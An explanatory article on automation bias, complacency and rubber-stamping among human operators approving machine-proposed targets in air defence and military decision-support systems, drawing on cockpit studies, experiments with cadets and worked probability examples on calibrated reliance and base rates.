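# Automation bias and rubber-stamping in decisions to use lethal force

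## What automation bias and rubber-stamping mean in a decision to fire

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant. Psychologists first studied it in airline cockpits. It matters in war because many weapons and targeting systems now propose targets and leave a person to approve or stop the attack, and that person is often the last safeguard against the machine's mistakes. Critics call the approval rubber-stamping when it no longer includes a check that could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

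An air-defence operator might see a symbol (a "track") moving towards the battery on a radar display, where the software has marked it hostile. The software bases that label on a handful of measurements: the object's position, speed and electronic emissions, and whether it answered the coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. The operator has between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to approve a missile launch.

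### Where the machine proposes and where the person can intervene

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set goals; staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attack; forces find and strike the target; and someone then assesses the damage. In real operations, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

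The air-defence operator works in the third phase, where the steps follow quickly: the radar detects an object, the user or the software identifies it, the most dangerous tracks are given priority, and a missile is fired. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis divide these steps between the user and the software. In both systems, either the user identifies every track by hand or the software does it, depending on the setting. Both can also pick out the threatening tracks and leave the user to engage them. In the most automatic setting, either system fires at whatever meets its preset parameters, and the user can only halt the engagement.

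In debates about autonomous weapons, a human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if a person can only stop an attack the system has begun. If the operator is distracted or can't decide, the attack goes ahead only when the operator is on the loop. To stop a mistaken attack, an on-the-loop operator has to notice the error and be sure enough of it to overrule the machine before impact. A Patriot battery's crew can be in either position, because the system has manual and automatic modes.

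A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Its screen may show a man's name instead of a track. According to Blanchard and Bruun, such a system can flag someone because his pattern of life correlates with that of other people who are themselves only suspects. His name is then a nomination, meaning a proposed target awaiting approval. Before a strike, people may still have to confirm who he is, choose a munition, estimate the harm to civilians and track him to an address. More people therefore have a chance to intervene than in air defence, usually with more time, but each also has a reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

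Decision-support software also filters and ranks the information that reaches the officer, so it shapes some of the evidence the officer would use to check its proposal. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias together can turn such a system into an autonomous weapon in practice, with an operator who passively approves, even though in principle a false nomination harms nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) makes the same complaint about policy, arguing that requiring a human in the loop creates a false sense of security if nobody asks what that human is able to do.

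### The errors and their names

Researchers sort errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. For example, an operator might approve firing at a friendly jet returning home because the software has classified it as an incoming missile, even though the altitude and speed on the same display fit a jet. An error of omission is failing to act or notice something because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might let a strike on a house go ahead as scheduled because the software meant to detect civilians has not flagged any, even though live video shows a family going in.

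In both examples, contrary evidence is within the person's reach. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat such evidence as necessary for automation bias. Someone who follows a wrong instruction that nothing contradicted has made a mistake, but not a biased one. The authors count only information that a person trained for the role could recognise as contradictory with proper effort, and they exclude information that design or workload puts out of practical reach. A file that takes ten minutes to open does not count for an operator with twenty seconds. So neither a wrongful strike nor a quick approval proves automation bias.

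Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when they supervise an automated system than when they do the task by hand. Roughly, complacency describes how a person monitors the system, while automation bias describes how they make decisions with it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, regard the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

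The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting or discounting machine advice that is good enough to follow. People tend to do this after seeing a system err, even when it still outperforms them. In air defence this can be as deadly as trusting too much, because a crew that disbelieves a correct warning may let a real missile through. Calibrated reliance lies between the two faults and means following the machine as often as its reliability in the situation justifies. This requires some benchmark for how much reliance is justified.

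Rubber-stamping, unlike automation bias, describes an approval rather than a state of mind. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it. If 95 of every 100 nominations are sound, a careful officer will approve about 95. An officer who rubber-stamps would approve the other five as well, and nobody can tell the two officers apart without knowing which nominations were bad.

### Weak and strong automation bias

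Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In *weak* automation bias, the person follows the machine's output, or relies on the absence of an alert, without consulting evidence within reach that contradicts it. An operator who never looks at the altitude reading shows this form, which they consider negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the person has attended to the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. An operator shows this form by reading the altitude, seeing that it doesn't fit a missile, and concluding that the computer must be right. They call this deference, which they define as treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. Moving the altitude reading to the middle of the screen could help the first operator but would do little for the second.

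The psychologist Linda Skitka took up this question before the labels existed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, she defined errors of commission to cover both cases, then tried to find out which one was occurring. She asked 70 students to imagine being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed each time. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1. If the students had discounted the gauges in favour of the computer, the average would have been clearly positive, but it was 0.01. They mostly went with whichever source had the higher stated reliability. A second version, about an overheating car, gave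 an average of −0.01.

Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her earlier simulator studies came from failing to check, which is the weak form. Her evidence only partly supports this. Her students behaved sensibly, but they saw both readings with an exact percentage attached to each, so somebody else had already done the hard part of judging how far to trust each source. A weapons operator rarely has such a number. The average also hid a split in the engine version, where one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

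For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues rely on newer studies from outside the military. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, about 7 per cent of all assisted estimates. Klingbeil and colleagues had players decide in a game whether to cooperate with a partner. Of the players who had judged their partner very likely to refuse, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

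A sceptic can answer that the pathologists may have been unsure of their first estimates, and that deferring to a good adviser when unsure is rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is warranted depends on the system's actual capabilities, not on the person's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure of his own view and knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few applicants of this kind, but follows it anyway because it is usually right. He does look biased, but he knows of a specific weakness in the tool, and nothing suggests that the pathologists did. Their 38 cases count as bias because of how they turned out. By that test, anyone who sensibly follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten is biased whenever the adviser is wrong. The game is better evidence because the label alone changed what people did, though playing a game is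 still quite different from deciding to kill.

### From cockpits to weapons

The cockpit research began with an engine fire much like the one in Skitka's scenario. In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani put pilots in a simulator where an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The term was in a title by 1996, when *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described work on "automation bias and countermeasures" at NASA's Ames Research Center. Two years later *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, still called it "recently documented" and defined it as the errors of omission and commission that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic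 being a mental shortcut. On this account, operators make these errors because they are saving effort, and they need not have any special faith in computers. Parasuraman and Manzey later emphasised overtrust instead, which fits the strong form more naturally.

Parasuraman and Riley defined three broader terms in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have done better. The third term, abuse, is quoted least but may be the most relevant to targeting. It means that designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

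Mary Cummings applied automation bias to weapons in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support, which used the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs of allied aircraft in Iraq as an example. Under her definition, a biased decision-maker either disregards contradictory information or does not search for it, so it covers both the strong and the weak form. Kahn notes that the term has since appeared in two diplomatic texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

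Findings from cockpits do not transfer exactly to decisions to fire. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine is aboard the aircraft and soon finds out, whereas an officer who approves a wrong name is usually far from the strike and may never learn of the error. The machine may also act as a moral buffer, distancing the officer psychologically from the consequences. These differences give the officer less reason to check than the pilot, though this is an inference, not a finding of the cockpit studies.

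### Bias and instructed acceptance

Automation bias can come from an organisation's procedures as well as from the operator's own thinking. Kahn and colleagues point out that the US Army and Navy operated very similar systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described the crews' training as rote drill. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify an Aegis track and warned them in its training material that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as an example of an organisation instilling automation bias in its users.

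Jovchevski and colleagues, by contrast, count deference to a machine as automation bias only when people overtrust it. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. Jovchevski and colleagues do not consider this automation bias. They apply the same reasoning to Lavender, the software that reportedly generated lists of potential targets for the Israeli army in Gaza. If the officers who approved its output had no reasonable time to verify it, they conclude, the wrongful killings that followed resulted from wrongful use of the system, not from the officers' bias.

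The two positions are compatible if one asks what the operator believes. When an institution's drills teach a crew to believe the machine, the crew develops real automation bias. When an order or a deadline makes the crew approve regardless of what they believe, the result is instructed acceptance. Both leave the same string of fast approvals in the record. One way to tell them apart would be to give the officer time and explicit permission to refuse, and see whether she starts catching bad nominations. An experimenter can arrange that, but an investigator working from logs and testimony after a war has to infer the answer from what the officers knew and what their superiors had told them to do.

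Automation bias and rubber-stamping need different remedies. Training about over-trust, or a display that clearly shows contrary evidence, is meant for an operator who believes the machine too readily. Neither helps an officer who already doubts the list but has orders to accept it. In her case, the commander has to change the order, allow more time for each decision, or protect the people who refuse.

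## How to tell over-trust from justified reliance

An officer who accepts nearly everything a machine proposes may be trusting it too much or making sensible use of a good tool. The answer depends on how accurate she and the machine are, how common real targets are, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When the operator and the machine disagree

Suppose an operator has to label radar tracks as hostile or friendly. She is right with probability *p* and the software is right with probability *q*. Their errors are independent, and half of all tracks are hostile. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the software is right and the operator wrong is *q*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is *p*(1 − *q*). Given a disagreement, then, the probability that the software is right is

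*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is above one half only if *q* is greater than *p*. An operator who knows nothing else about the track should follow whichever of the two has the better record.

Suppose an operator is right 72 per cent of the time and the software is no better than a coin toss (*q* = 0.5). The formula gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.36) = 0.28, so each time she gives way, her chance of being right falls from 72 to 28 per cent. Participants in Colin Holbrook's simulated drone strikes reduced their accuracy in this way, because they usually gave way to advice that was in fact random. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.78, and the same operator would be right to give way just as often.

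If the better software is right in 78 per cent of its disagreements with an operator, and she can't tell one disagreement from another, she should side with it every time. She will then be right in 78 cases out of 100. If she sided with it in 78 cases picked at random, she would be right in only about 66. Overruling it makes sense when something about the case in hand changes the odds. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it in snowy landscapes. An operator who knows that a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed has a similar reason to overrule the software.

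Real errors are often correlated, because the person and the machine read the same faulty data. The rule about *p* and *q* still holds, since whichever of the two is right more often overall must also be right in more of the disagreements. But correlation makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. With independent errors, an operator at 72 per cent and software at 90 per cent are both wrong in about 4 per cent of the cases where they agree. If their overall accuracy stays the same but bad data misleads both of them in 5 per cent of all cases, that figure doubles to about 8 per cent, and every shared mistake looks like confirmation. At the extreme, an operator who forms her opinion by reading the software's label will always agree with it, so her agreement is no evidence that the label is correct.

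### When real targets are rare

Friend and foe are rarely equally likely. When software that is 90 per cent accurate marks a track as hostile and the operator takes it to be friendly, the probability that the track is hostile is 0.78 at even odds, but 0.28 if only one track in ten is hostile. The probability falls even though the software and the operator are both as accurate as before. These figures assume that each is equally accurate on friends and foes.

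The effect is larger when software screens a whole population. In an invented example, a classifier screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2 per cent) are combatants. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). It therefore flags 1,800 combatants and 4,900 of the 98,000 other people. Only about 27 per cent of the 6,700 people flagged are combatants, even though the classifier has sorted almost 95 per cent of the population correctly. For combatants to make up 90 per cent of those flagged, the specificity would have to be about 99.8 per cent.

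A quoted error rate therefore needs to specify what it is a share of. Journalists reported a rate of roughly 10 per cent for Lavender, which would be much worse as a share of all the civilians screened than as a share of the names on a list.

Human review would improve the invented list, but not enough to make most of the approved names correct. A reviewer who judges each name independently and is right 72 per cent of the time would reject most of the machine's mistakes, but she would still approve 1,372 people who are not combatants, along with 1,296 who are. Combatants would be about 49 per cent of the names she approved.

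### What a mistake costs

Whether any of these probabilities is high enough to justify firing depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with holding fire, attacking a lawful target does an amount of good *B* and attacking an unlawful one does an amount of harm *C*. If *t* is the probability that the target is lawful, firing is worthwhile on average when *tB* is greater than (1 − *t*)*C*, that is, when *t* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a wrongful attack does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the threshold is 0.9. Firing on the unreviewed list above, at 27 per cent, would make sense only to someone who thought the harm of a wrongful attack was less than about 37 per cent of the good done by a rightful one.

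Commanders and lawyers have to supply the values of *B* and *C*, which differ between kinds of attack. In air defence, *B* includes the lives that would be lost if the crew let a real missile through, which lowers the threshold. A strike on a house can sometimes wait for better information, so there is less to gain from striking immediately.

The threshold also means that an operator can believe the software is probably right and still have good reason not to fire. If the odds are even, as in the first example, and the 90 per cent accurate software marks a track as hostile while the operator thinks it is friendly, the probability that the software is right is 0.78. But if firing wrongly does four times as much harm as firing rightly does good, the threshold is 0.8, so she should hold fire, and an observer would be wrong to attribute her refusal to algorithm aversion.

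### Knowing one's own accuracy

This arithmetic assumes that the officer knows both *p* and *q*, but people are often wrong about *p*. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 online participants to look at 160 photographs and estimate the probability that the person in each was over 21, as half of them were. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for some of the pictures. Among participants of equal ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI, with a one-standard-deviation improvement raising the benefit by 20 per cent. Caplin and colleagues explain that underconfident people defer too much to a poor adviser and overconfident people override a good one.

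*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people were mostly overconfident in their own judgment. Participants classified statements as true or false with help from an AI that gave an accurate probability for each. Where the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave the AI's estimate about the weight it deserved but put too much weight on their own impressions. Checking facts online is very different from targeting, and nobody's life depended on the answers, but the results count against assuming that people who see a machine's recommendation will give it too much weight.

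### Measuring reliance in experiments

An experimenter who knows the right answers can measure more than how often people agree with a machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice, most of which recorded each person's answer before and after the advice. Eight studies reported a switching rate, the share of first answers that participants changed after receiving advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that this rate alone doesn't show whether the changes improved the answers.

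Ten studies used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. An older method, equally common in the review, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake unaided. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, so their methods are more useful for studying officers than their findings are.

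Sorting cases by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong still leaves a puzzle, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to resolve. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers examine individual mistakes, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as relying too much.

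Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare it with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. They split the person's losses into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

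The operator who sided with the software in 78 randomly picked disagreements out of 100 shows why reliance loss should be separated from discrimination loss. Suppose the evidence on her screen was enough to settle every case. A rational reader would have sided with the software in exactly the 78 cases where it was right, and so been right all 100 times. The operator sided with it equally often, so her reliance loss was zero. But because she picked the cases at random, she was right only about 66 times, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Siding with the software every time would have made her right 78 times.

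### A test for rubber-stamping

That operator was a rubber stamp, even though she overruled the software in 22 disagreements, because she sided with it at the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Likewise, someone who reviews nominations is a rubber stamp if she approves bad ones at the same rate as good ones. Her approval then carries no information. If combatants make up 27 per cent of the names that reach her, they will make up 27 per cent of the names she approves, whereas the independent reviewer described earlier raised the share to 49 per cent.

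An approval rate can't distinguish over-trust from justified reliance because it combines good and bad nominations, as the earlier example of 95 sound nominations in every 100 showed. Review time alone is also weak evidence. One look at an altitude reading may be enough in some cases, while an officer can spend half an hour on paperwork without testing the identification. Timing is much stronger evidence when an investigator knows what the check involves. If a phone call was the only way to confirm a man's identity, an officer who approved the nomination after 15 seconds did not make that call during the review, though a colleague may have made it earlier.

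A commander could test for over-trust directly by slipping nominations she knows to be bad into the queue, with a safeguard further down the line to stop any attack on them, and comparing how often the reviewer approves these and the sound ones. The test doesn't need many planted errors. A reviewer who rubber-stamps 95 per cent of all nominations has about a 60 per cent chance of approving all of ten planted errors, while one who catches half of the bad nominations has about a 0.1 per cent chance. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the machine's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches a nomination for a six-year-old may still approve one for a man who only shares a militant's name.

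Reliable information that emerges later about who the targets were can serve the same purpose without deception. It usually covers only part of the list, because investigators learn more about the people an army attacked than about those whose names a reviewer rejected. They can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of all the nominations. If the approved people were no more likely to be valid targets than those in the sample, the review did not improve accuracy. The comparison is only as reliable as the checks behind it. If an army records everyone it kills as a combatant, mistaken approvals will not appear in its records.

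Failing the test doesn't prove over-trust. Fok imagines a person who is right 60 per cent of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. When the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is the right policy, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong. Fok calls this *strategy-graded* reliance and prefers it to *outcome-graded* reliance, in which the decision would be judged a mistake because of bad luck. Someone who always follows this policy also approves bad answers as often as good ones. The policy is justified, but the approval doesn't protect against the machine's mistakes, so a government that has adopted the policy can't also cite the human reviewer as a safeguard.

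A reviewer adds something only if she can check an answer with less effort, or more reliably, than she could work it out herself. Fok gives an example in which even a bad adviser helps. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone receives answers that are right only 10 per cent of the time, but she can tell at once which ones are right. She accepts those and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82 per cent. In targeting, an officer can check a claim that a man is in a certain building against live video, but she has much less evidence for checking a claim that his habits resemble a militant's.

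### Why a reliable machine erodes checking

The formulas treat *p* as fixed, but an operator's accuracy depends on how closely she looks, and she has less reason to look closely when the machine is good. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain this through attention. An operator usually has several tasks, and checking the machine takes time from the others. If the machine errs once in ten cases, she regularly finds errors when she checks, but if it errs once in a thousand, she may check for weeks and find none. Skipping a check almost never has a visible consequence either, because the machine was almost certainly right. She can drift out of the habit of checking without deciding to trust the machine completely.

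If this is correct, people should miss the most errors when other work competes for their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency under those conditions. People should also miss a larger share of a machine's failures when the machine is more reliable, and noticing a failure should make them resume checking for a while. Expertise should offer little protection, since experts have limited attention too. The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that automation bias can affect decisions by teams as well as individuals.

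A system can be safer overall even if it makes its operators check less carefully. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system errs in 10 per cent of cases and its operators miss 30 per cent of those errors, while a better system errs in 1 per cent of cases and its operators miss 80 per cent. The first lets through an average of 3 errors per hundred cases and the second 0.8, so fewer people die by mistake with the second system, even though its operators would do worse on any test of vigilance.

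Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in medical work such as reading scans and heart traces even when people had only one task to do. People can also make less effort without over-trusting the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement, and they still gave too much weight to their own judgement.

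Some of the decline in checking is reasonable. A check is worth making when the chance that it will catch an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, outweighs the burden of checking. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, a clerk could reasonably stop checking invoices. An officer who has an hour before a strike on a house could rarely justify skipping the check, because it would take little effort and an error would do great harm. A missile crew with 20 seconds has a harder choice, since checking may use up the time it needs to fire.

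## Why approving a machine's choice may feel less like one's own act

An officer who doesn't feel that a wrongful strike would be her doing will see less point in checking a nomination. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the worry that someone who acts on her own judgement has to live with the regret if it goes wrong, while someone who defers to a machine can share the burden with the system and with whoever authorised its use. On this view, deference protects her from other people's blame, her own guilt, or both.

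A weaker sense of responsibility could lead an operator to check less without making her attack more often. Suppose she feels only half responsible for both good and bad outcomes. She then gives half as much weight to the good of a rightful attack (*B*) and the harm of a wrongful one (*C*), so the probability that an attack is rightful above which she would approve it, *C*/(*B* + *C*), does not change. But checking takes as much effort as before, so a check must prevent twice as much expected harm to seem worthwhile. If she halves only the weight she gives to harm, the threshold for attacking also falls. Where a wrongful attack does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, it drops from 90 per cent to about 82.

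### Diffusion, buffering and disengagement

Three mechanisms could make an officer approve a nomination she doubts. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task each feel less answerable for the result than someone working alone. It may lead each person who handles a nomination to leave the checking to the others, even when no machine is involved. If diffusion is the cause, the officer should object more often when she knows she is the only reviewer, and removing the software while keeping the other reviewers should change little.

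In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings argues that an interface can act as a moral buffer, distancing people from what they do with it. She had used the term in the title of a 2004 article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*. One of her examples is APACHE, hospital software that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but staff who came to rely on it could tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Another example is a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

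Cummings combines two ideas that predict different behaviour. If the screen makes the victims seem remote, the officer should find it easier to fire whether or not the computer recommends it. If the computer seems to be deciding, she should be more likely to follow its recommendation, whether that is to fire or to hold fire.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-censure in order to do what they would otherwise condemn. Cummings considers buffering related but distinct, since people can use a buffer to disengage. Bandura's theory also overlaps with diffusion, because he counted spreading responsibility across a group as one way of disengaging. Disengagement differs in its motive, because a disengaging officer wants the strike to go ahead, or wants to clear her queue, and uses the machine's label as an excuse. Without the label, she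 would probably find another excuse. If she wants the strike, she would probably also accept advice to attack but question advice to hold fire.

Cummings makes an argument but does not test it. She relies partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. This supports the idea that distance matters, but the authority was a man in the room, and no computer recommended anything. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But the students were only answering questions, and did not have to decide whether to approve a strike they doubted.

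The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of a slower danger, which she calls moral deskilling. Dobos and colleagues explain that ethical judgement is a skill that needs practice, so people who keep handing hard decisions to a machine may lose the ability to make them. An officer who had lost this skill would have no doubt to suppress when she reviewed a nomination. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't detect this loss. Jovchevski and colleagues object to deference even where no skill is lost, because they think an operator in a high-stakes role has a duty to exercise her own judgement.

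### How responsible people feel

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing things through one's own voluntary actions. Psychologists can ask people about it, but people may give whatever answer reflects well on them. Many experiments therefore use an indirect measure, which Berberian and colleagues explain in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). People perceive the delay between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues used this measure in a flight simulator and found that the sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose.

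Emilie Caspar and colleagues applied the measure to obedience. In the design described in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, a participant either decides freely whether to give a "victim" a painful shock or receives an order about it. In both experiments in *Only giving orders?* (2018), participants estimated longer delays when they obeyed than when they chose freely, whatever the status of the person giving the orders. Harming someone under orders seems to feel less like one's own act. But an order removes the choice that a recommendation leaves open, and an experiment that requires obedience can't show how readily people defer to bad advice.

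In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) replaced the order with help from a machine. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators looking at a radar grid, where a white square marked an enemy and each grey square marked ten allies. If they spared the enemy, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies at risk, and their probability of death ranged from 10 to 50 per cent depending on their distance. The cadets completed one block of trials with a basic aid for judging distance, one with an added gauge of the risk to allies, and one in which the system recommended whether to attack.

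After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation, although the last two did not differ significantly. The cadets also estimated delays after each decision, as an indirect measure of agency. Unexpectedly, the machine's help had no significant effect on these estimates. The estimates also indicated less agency in the trials that put allies at risk than in the easy ones, whereas Salatino and colleagues had predicted more.

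The cadets may have given lower ratings simply because the recommendation had helped them decide, not because they felt detached. This would explain why the ratings fell while the delay estimates did not.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller drop in a later experiment. In it, 36 cadets and officers decided on drone attacks within either 15 or 4 seconds, with and without advice from an AI. They rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome of each decision. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Having less time lowered the average from 73 to 71.

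People's sense of responsibility may depend less on whether a machine takes part than on whether it leaves them more than one option. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 civilians oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. Every participant saw the drone crash in the last round. Those with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group did not hold the system's developer any more responsible than the other groups did.

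A screen that shows an officer one name to approve or reject resembles the single-option condition. The single-option group rejected what the AI offered in 22 of 700 decisions, compared with 6 to 11 of 700 in each of the other groups, which doesn't fit the idea that people who feel less responsible approve everything. However, refusals were rare in every group, and refusing could not save the drone.

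### Whether the feeling changes the decision

In the 2023 experiment, the machine's help had no significant effect on how often the cadets attacked. This is weaker evidence against deference than it looks. The system recommended whichever option had the lower expected losses. With 20 allies at a 30 per cent risk, for example, attacking would kill six on average and holding fire would result in five deaths, so it advised against attacking. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risk, this rule favours attacking in seven and holding fire in seven, with one tie. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would therefore attack in about half of the difficult trials, and so would one who calculated the expected losses herself. The actual rate was 54 per cent.

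How often the cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses is more telling. They did so in 94 per cent of all trials with the basic aid, 93 per cent with the gauge and 96 per cent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the gauge and the recommendation was significant. The recommendation influenced them, but it always favoured the option with the lower expected losses, so the experiment could not show whether they would follow wrong advice.

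In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers took the role of drone operators and decided whether to bomb a position, with and without an AI and under high or low time pressure. To find morally difficult cases, five officers had rated 128 situations that varied in the value of the target and the danger to civilians and allies. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make these wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, and they felt less responsible when working with the AI.

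Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim about buffering, because it measured felt responsibility and deference to wrong advice in the same people. But the AI could have affected each separately. A participant might follow the advice because she thinks the system knows something she doesn't, and report less responsibility because it took part. The results under time pressure also count against a simple causal chain, because felt responsibility fell most when participants had little time, but deference didn't increase. Participants also seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, which is when a buffer would help them most.

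Some experiments outside the military measured harm to another person. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People with stronger prosocial attitudes involved the AI more often, so the difference does not seem to come from selfish people choosing to use it. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. Their behavior looks more like moral disengagement than buffering, because they had something to gain and sought out an excuse. An officer gains nothing comparable from a wrongful strike, except perhaps time or a better tally.

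If machines provide a special buffer, their advice should sway moral choices more than the same advice from a person. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that human and machine advice had similar influence on choices in moral dilemmas. In *Robots in the moral loop*, about half of the cadets moved towards the option that served the greater number after receiving advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. They explained their choices by the expected outcomes, duties of protection, trust in their teammate and their own values. By contrast, in a cooperation game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, only advice labelled as coming from an AI changed what players did. Even where human and machine advice have equal influence, people could be diffusing responsibility, since any adviser can share the blame, or they could simply be persuaded by the advice.

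### Fear of blame

An officer who wants to avoid blame has some reason to involve a machine. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. But an officer who approves a machine's nomination has not delegated the decision, and her name will be on the record. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers with no meaningful choice can end up as scapegoats.

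The way people describe a system also affects whom they blame. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor on harm caused by AI, which compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with phrases that presented the system as a tool somebody had used. The wording significantly changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially if they had little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that describing software as an agent may shift perceived responsibility away from developers and organisations and onto both the user and the machine.

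The law doesn't let a commander hand her responsibility to software. Under international criminal law, commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This gives a commander a reason to check the machine's choice, provided she expects an investigation, but it doesn't determine what she or her staff will feel when they approve it.

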